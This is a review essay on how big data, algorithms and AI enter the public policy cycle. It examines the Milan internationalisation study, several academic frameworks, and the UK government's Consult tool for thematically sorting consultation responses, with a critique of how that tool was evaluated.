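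The analysts had to decide what "international" meant and where Milan ended. They proposed categories such as business, education and entertainment, and algorithms to reconcile data about the whole region with data about single districts. These choices were political as well as technical, since a city can look more international when judged by its nightlife than by its universities. They are the study's best evidence of analysts' power. They show that the analysts could influence the result, but not that they did so for their own ends. The researchers say such intentions are hard to detect.

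The leader had power too. When the analysts wanted to divide monthly figures into daily estimates, the leader called it manipulation. Statistical charts did not impress the leader ("the data don't tell me anything"), so the designers drew maps, and the two sides then looked for stories to tell with them. They dropped some comparisons with other cities because the data did not match, and others because they made Milan look less international than the leader wanted. The analysts considered incomplete information incorrect, but they gave way several times.

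One piece of this evidence is weak because Van der Voort and colleagues describe the exclusion of sources inconsistently. In their analysis, they say that the leader excluded sources for privacy reasons, against the analysts' wishes. In their account of the project, a feasibility test ruled out Facebook because of privacy, the leader was disappointed, and the analysts had to defend the choice. The abandoned comparisons are better evidence for the information market.

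The "decision-maker" in Milan led an association and was preparing a public debate. The case shows how people negotiate over what data will show, but no government decision followed in which to trace the effect. The researchers say that two cases cannot establish firm conclusions. They do not reject the rational view either. They found support for all four theses and think each explains part of what happens.

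### How far the objection reaches

Janssen and Helbig take politics into account and do not believe that data automatically improves policy. They warn about lobbying with open data, a practice much like an information market outside government, and they concede that participation may be merely symbolic.

The objection is more damaging to their account of the policy-maker's own work. They recognise that government and the public have unequal power, but they treat the people who check and summarise the material as potentially neutral. Tilburg and Milan suggest that this work is already political. For example, someone who sorts 400 comments about a school street into "speed", "parking" and "other" makes complaints from the parallel street easy to overlook, perhaps without meaning to.

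The quality assurance that Janssen and Helbig describe would catch only some of this. They want policy-makers to test arguments, check calculations and validate models. In Milan, every published figure could have passed such tests while the unflattering comparisons went unpublished. Checking for such omissions requires a record of what the team tried and discarded, and somebody outside the team who can read it.

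However, Van der Voort and colleagues do not show that big data makes the problem worse. They did not compare their cases with decisions based on older kinds of information. People can withhold a plain number just as easily, as Dutch officials did in the dispute over gas extraction.

Their framework also has only two main roles, the analyst and the decision-maker, whereas Janssen and Helbig focus on what happens when citizens take part. A minister can ignore measurements that residents collect themselves. But if residents can also obtain the government's data and the rules for combining it, they can redo the analysis with other categories or restore a comparison that somebody dropped. Open data would then give some protection against the politics of algorithms, provided that the residents, or someone working for them, had the skills to use it.

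## Algorithms and AI in the policy cycle, 2016 to 2026

Janssen and Helbig wanted citizens to supply more of the evidence for policy and expected officials to analyse it. From about 2016, researchers on the policy cycle turned to algorithms and AI that could do the analysis. Citizens still appear in this research, but more often as sources of data, through their online posts and phones, than as people with a say in the outcome.

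### A faster cycle

In *Big data in the policy cycle*, Höchtl, Parycek and Schöllhammer (2016) wanted officials to evaluate a policy at every stage instead of only at the end. They thought this would shorten the cycle. They had in mind daily census figures, algorithms that estimate the effects of policies, and estimates of public opinion from social media. In the school street, officials could simulate the traffic before they choose speed bumps and later search local social media posts for complaints from the parallel street.

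The article is theoretical and reports no trial. Höchtl and colleagues also point out that a department needs a good deal of freedom to change a policy as soon as the data look bad, but departments with that freedom tend to keep their data to themselves. Drawing on earlier research, they attribute 80 to 90% of failed government IT projects to departments that could not or would not share data, a problem that faster analysis does not solve.

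Valle-Cruz, Criado and colleagues went further in 2020 and described a "dynamic" policy cycle. According to Université Laval's *Évaluer le cycle des politiques publiques à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, a French summary of their article, they expected AI to generate scenarios and feedback for each stage in real time. Agenda-setting could then coincide with evaluation, and a decision could almost coincide with its implementation. They also saw risks, including biased algorithms, more state control and the exclusion of people with poor access to technology.

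They based this on a review of about 50 publications from 2010 to 2019 and a closer look at selected cases. Most of the case studies did not describe how officials carried out each stage, and researchers had studied the benefits of AI more than its problems. The near-instant cycle is therefore a forecast. It would also make public participation harder. If a system adjusts the speed limit outside the school every morning, parents have no obvious moment to object, unless the council lets them debate the system's rules first.

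Longo and Dobell (2018), in *The Limits of Policy Analytics*, had already questioned how many problems suit policy analytics, the use of large data sets and computational analysis to support policy decisions. In their view, it works when people agree on the objective and the effects appear quickly, as with smart toll lanes. Many policies, however, change behaviour only over long periods, and analysts can often observe the change only indirectly. A town can use sensors to learn within a day whether cars have slowed down, but accidents outside a school are rare, so it may need years to learn whether fewer children get hurt.

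Longo and Dobell open with a 1973 *Business Week* article that promised economists a "mathematical supertool" that "actually tells you what policy to use". AI has improved enormously since they wrote, so their doubts about the quality of the analysis may be out of date. Their point about slow problems still holds, because analysts with better software must still wait until next year for next year's accident figures.

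### Janssen's later work on algorithms

In 2016 Janssen and George Kuk warned that algorithms can introduce unintended bias, reinforce past discrimination or favour a political orientation. They also argued that people must stay involved when a decision depends on circumstances missing from the data. Human involvement may not help, however, if people cannot tell when an algorithm is wrong.

Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, tested this with applications for asylum and residence permits in the Netherlands. They built realistic cases from public information about the Dutch immigration service, with details such as the applicant's country, age, income and reasons for coming. They used only uncontested decisions, so that each case had a correct answer, and added exceptions and ambiguities. Participants, some with experience of the subject and some without,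 had to grant or reject applications under three conditions:

- **No algorithm.** Participants decided from the case description alone.
- **Business rules.** A system applied rules that people had written from the law, and participants could trace how it reached its suggestion.
- **Machine learning.** A system that had learned from earlier cases gave a suggestion and a level of certainty, without its reasoning.

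Participants made more correct decisions with an algorithm than without one. Some of the algorithm's suggestions were deliberately wrong. Experience and traceable suggestions together helped participants spot the wrong ones, but even experienced participants missed some.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of an explanation, because the rules and the machine learning differed in other ways too. Later research has not settled whether explanations help. Haag, in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments with 4,589 participants because some studies had found that explanations improve decisions, while others had found no benefit or even harm.

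The experiment also predates chatbots, from a time when a typical system gave a yes or no and a percentage. Still, it makes Janssen and Helbig's demand for quality assurance more specific. It suggests that a trained official with a clear explanation will catch some errors and miss others. An agency could find out how many its own staff miss by inserting wrong suggestions into their work, as the researchers did.

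In *Responsible governance of generative AI*, Janssen (2025) discusses AI that produces text, images and code on request. Janssen expects AI to influence and perhaps transform the policy cycle, and cites the paper with Helbig at that point. The citation can support only the broader idea that technology changes policy-making.

Janssen's main worry is that generative AI lets staff write reports on subjects they know little about, which he compares to giving car keys to somebody who cannot drive. A non-expert may be unable to check the result, and he adds that experts may not manage it either. He and Helbig gave the job of checking to policy-makers. He now argues that software vendors, developers, managers and users should be jointly accountable, because they all affect what a system does and each can therefore leave responsibility to the others. That is a fair description of the problem, although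 under joint accountability each party can still easily leave responsibility to the others.

### What governments plan

Lnenicka, Clarinval and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Policymaking*, searched the policy documents of eight European countries for ways of using AI in policy-making. They identified 33 actions and assigned them to stages of the policy cycle. Several concern data infrastructure, digital public services and agenda-setting, but far fewer deal with monitoring, evaluation or responsibility for the results.

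The earlier researchers expected nearly the reverse. Höchtl and Valle-Cruz, with their respective colleagues, thought evaluation would change most, because machines could do it continuously. One possible reason for the difference is that ministers can announce a new digital service, while continuous evaluation may show that their policies are failing.

Policy documents record plans, however, so the 33 actions may include tools that ministries never build and omit chatbots that officials use every day. The count is therefore weak evidence of how much AI these governments use, and no evidence of whether AI improves their policies.

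Examples of actual use are easier to find at the start of the cycle. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, describes how software grouped and summarised the proposals on Decide Madrid, a website where residents suggest policies to the city council. He also reports experiments with more than 5,000 participants in which an AI system, the "Habermas Machine", wrote statements of a group's shared opinion and did better than human mediators. He warns that such tools may give too much weight to people who are comfortable online, much as Detroit's planning game did without AI.

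### Sorting consultation responses in Britain

The British government runs 500 to 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials or hired consultants traditionally read a sample, draw up a list of themes, and then go through every response to note which themes it mentions. Consult, a tool from the government's own Incubator for AI, takes over much of this work. It uses a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that can also classify and summarise it. The process has three steps:

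1. **Theme generation.** The software goes through the responses to each question and produces a list of common themes.
2. **Theme sign-off.** The policy team adds, edits or removes themes.
3. **Theme mapping.** The language model attaches one or more of the approved themes to each response. A dashboard shows how often each theme occurs, and officials can open the original responses.

In the school street example, an official could add a missing theme for the parallel street in the second step, but only if the official knew about the complaints there.

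The most detailed test is Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. In the first round, two reviewers each checked the themes Consult had attached to 1,000 responses for each of the 17 questions. In the second round, a single reviewer checked up to 5,000 responses per question. In total, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses.

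The main measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepts and the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. For example, if the tool attaches "speed" and "parking" to a comment, and the reviewer accepts both and adds "noise", the two shares are 2/2 and 2/3, and F1 is 0.8.

The table combines these results with scores for two other consultations, taken from an October 2025 press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

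| Consultation | Tool and reviewer | Two reviewers or groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | No score |
| Review of the water sector | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits, main responses | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, first round | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, second round | 0.86 | No score |

Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's choices were closer to the reviewers' than the reviewers' were to each other. In the benefits consultation, the design of the test makes this result likely, because reviewers saw the themes Consult had already ticked and changed them if necessary. Suppose one reviewer adds "noise" to the tool's two themes and another adds "cost". Each reviewer scores 0.8 against the tool, but they score only 0.67 against each other. Reviewers will agree more with the tool than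 with each other unless they mostly make the same corrections.

The scores for the main responses also come from different rounds, and experts gave more feedback on the themes between those rounds. The evaluation is somewhat reassuring, because reviewers would have agreed more with each other if Consult had kept making the same obvious mistakes. But it cannot measure how well Consult matches people who have not seen its answers.

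The results for campaign responses, which people sent through a third-party website, are more worrying. The two reviewers agreed with each other slightly more than with the tool, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The tool's score nearly doubled in the second round, and Incubator for AI does not explain why. Such a large increase suggests that the score depends heavily on the list of themes or on who the reviewers are.

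An earlier and much smaller test seems to have avoided the problem of ready-made answers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes it in its May 2025 public record of the tool. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague's choice of themes counted as correct. Consult matched the senior colleague's themes 62% of the time, and the advisers matched them 70 to 73% of the time. The advisers matched each other only 62% of the time, so much of the labelling is a matter of judgement. Consult then ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, and it might well beat the advisers if the test were repeated.

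For policy, the order of the themes may matter more than any single label. In the benefits consultation, the reviewers' corrections moved a theme by half a place in the ranking on average, and by three places at most. These figures exclude themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. Excluding rare themes is reasonable for measuring general opinion, but a consultation can also reveal a fact that nobody in the department knew. A warning that a proposal would break another law is important even if only one respondent gives it.

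### How much time it saves

In the early test, Consult took three minutes on the sample and the advisers took six hours. According to the press release, processing for the water review took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking. Individual checks are fairly quick. In the benefits consultation, half took 19 seconds or less.

The government's larger claim, that Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year, is a projection. According to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team is testing the tool on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

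The press release reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is also flattering, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. The tool's lead is much smaller in the F1 scores for the same review.

About 96% of the 50,114 responses to the water review came through campaigns by four organisations (Independent Water Commission, 2025). One campaign's 970 responses all followed a single template. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations one by one. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but it means that a company could expect an expert to read its evidence in full, while a member of the public could expect software to sort theirs. Earlier consultations may have been no fairer, since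 a tired official labelling 10,000 comments does not read them closely either.

### What remains for officials

Consult performs most of the aggregating, one of the roles that Janssen and Helbig described. It reduces thousands of comments to a table of themes, which officials use to write the report. Officials still decide what the table means and what to recommend, although the themes at the top of a dashboard will probably also come first in the report.

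People still do the quality assurance, and there is more of it than before. The policy team has to approve the themes and check a sample of the labels, and someone has to judge whether the tool is good enough to use. For the benefits consultation, the team that built Consult also evaluated it. The team has published the code, so outsiders can examine the software, but an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

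Consult leaves orchestration almost unchanged. Officials still choose the questions, whom to invite and when to ask. If a minister has already decided, Consult will only help the department learn sooner what the public would have preferred. DSIT hopes cheaper analysis will allow more consultations and make the public more likely to influence policy. The first is plausible, but the second depends on ministers, and none of the tests measured it.

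Departments also have a legal duty to properly read and consider the responses they receive, and DSIT acknowledges concerns about how AI fits with this duty. It is unclear whether an official has considered a comment that only software has processed.

Even the choice of software involves judgement. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports on a study in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations documents through four kinds of AI analysis. Officials might, for instance, paste a text into a chatbot, send a whole archive through a commercial model, or use a statistical model to map its topics. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods, so officials must weigh speed, cost, depth and oversight themselves. The choice affects which evidence a government sees and resembles the choices that gave analysts influence in Milan.

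### Skills

Janssen and Helbig wanted new curricula and textbooks for policy-makers. Officials only had to read a statement about how Consult and its model work to use the tool's early version. That may be enough to operate a dashboard, but it is unlikely to teach anyone to notice that a theme is missing or that reviewers in a test were given the answers in advance.

Concern about skills predates generative AI. Longo and Dobell listed weak data skills among public servants, and the resulting dependence on consultants, as a barrier to policy analytics. Consult could reduce spending on consultants, but a department that cannot judge the tool would depend on the Incubator for AI instead. Mellouli, Janssen and Ojo (2024), in *Introduction to the Issue on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, also expect civil servants to need new capabilities. They list "fewer mistakes" among AI's possible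 benefits for policy-making and the replication of human errors among its risks. The ability of staff to recognise errors will partly determine which of these a government gets.

Medaglia makes AI literacy the first of three recommendations to governments, ahead of accountability rules and public infrastructure. He cites research from 2025 in which public servants still saw generative AI mostly as a way to save time. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, and of deskilling, the loss of skills people no longer practise.

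Deskilling is a particular problem for a tool like Consult. Officials can improve its list of themes because they know the subject, some of them from years of reading what the public writes. A new official who has only seen the dashboard would be less able to do this. Departments could ask staff to label a few hundred responses by hand in each consultation before they see the tool's answers. This would use up a few days of the time saved, but it would maintain the skill and test the software more fairly.
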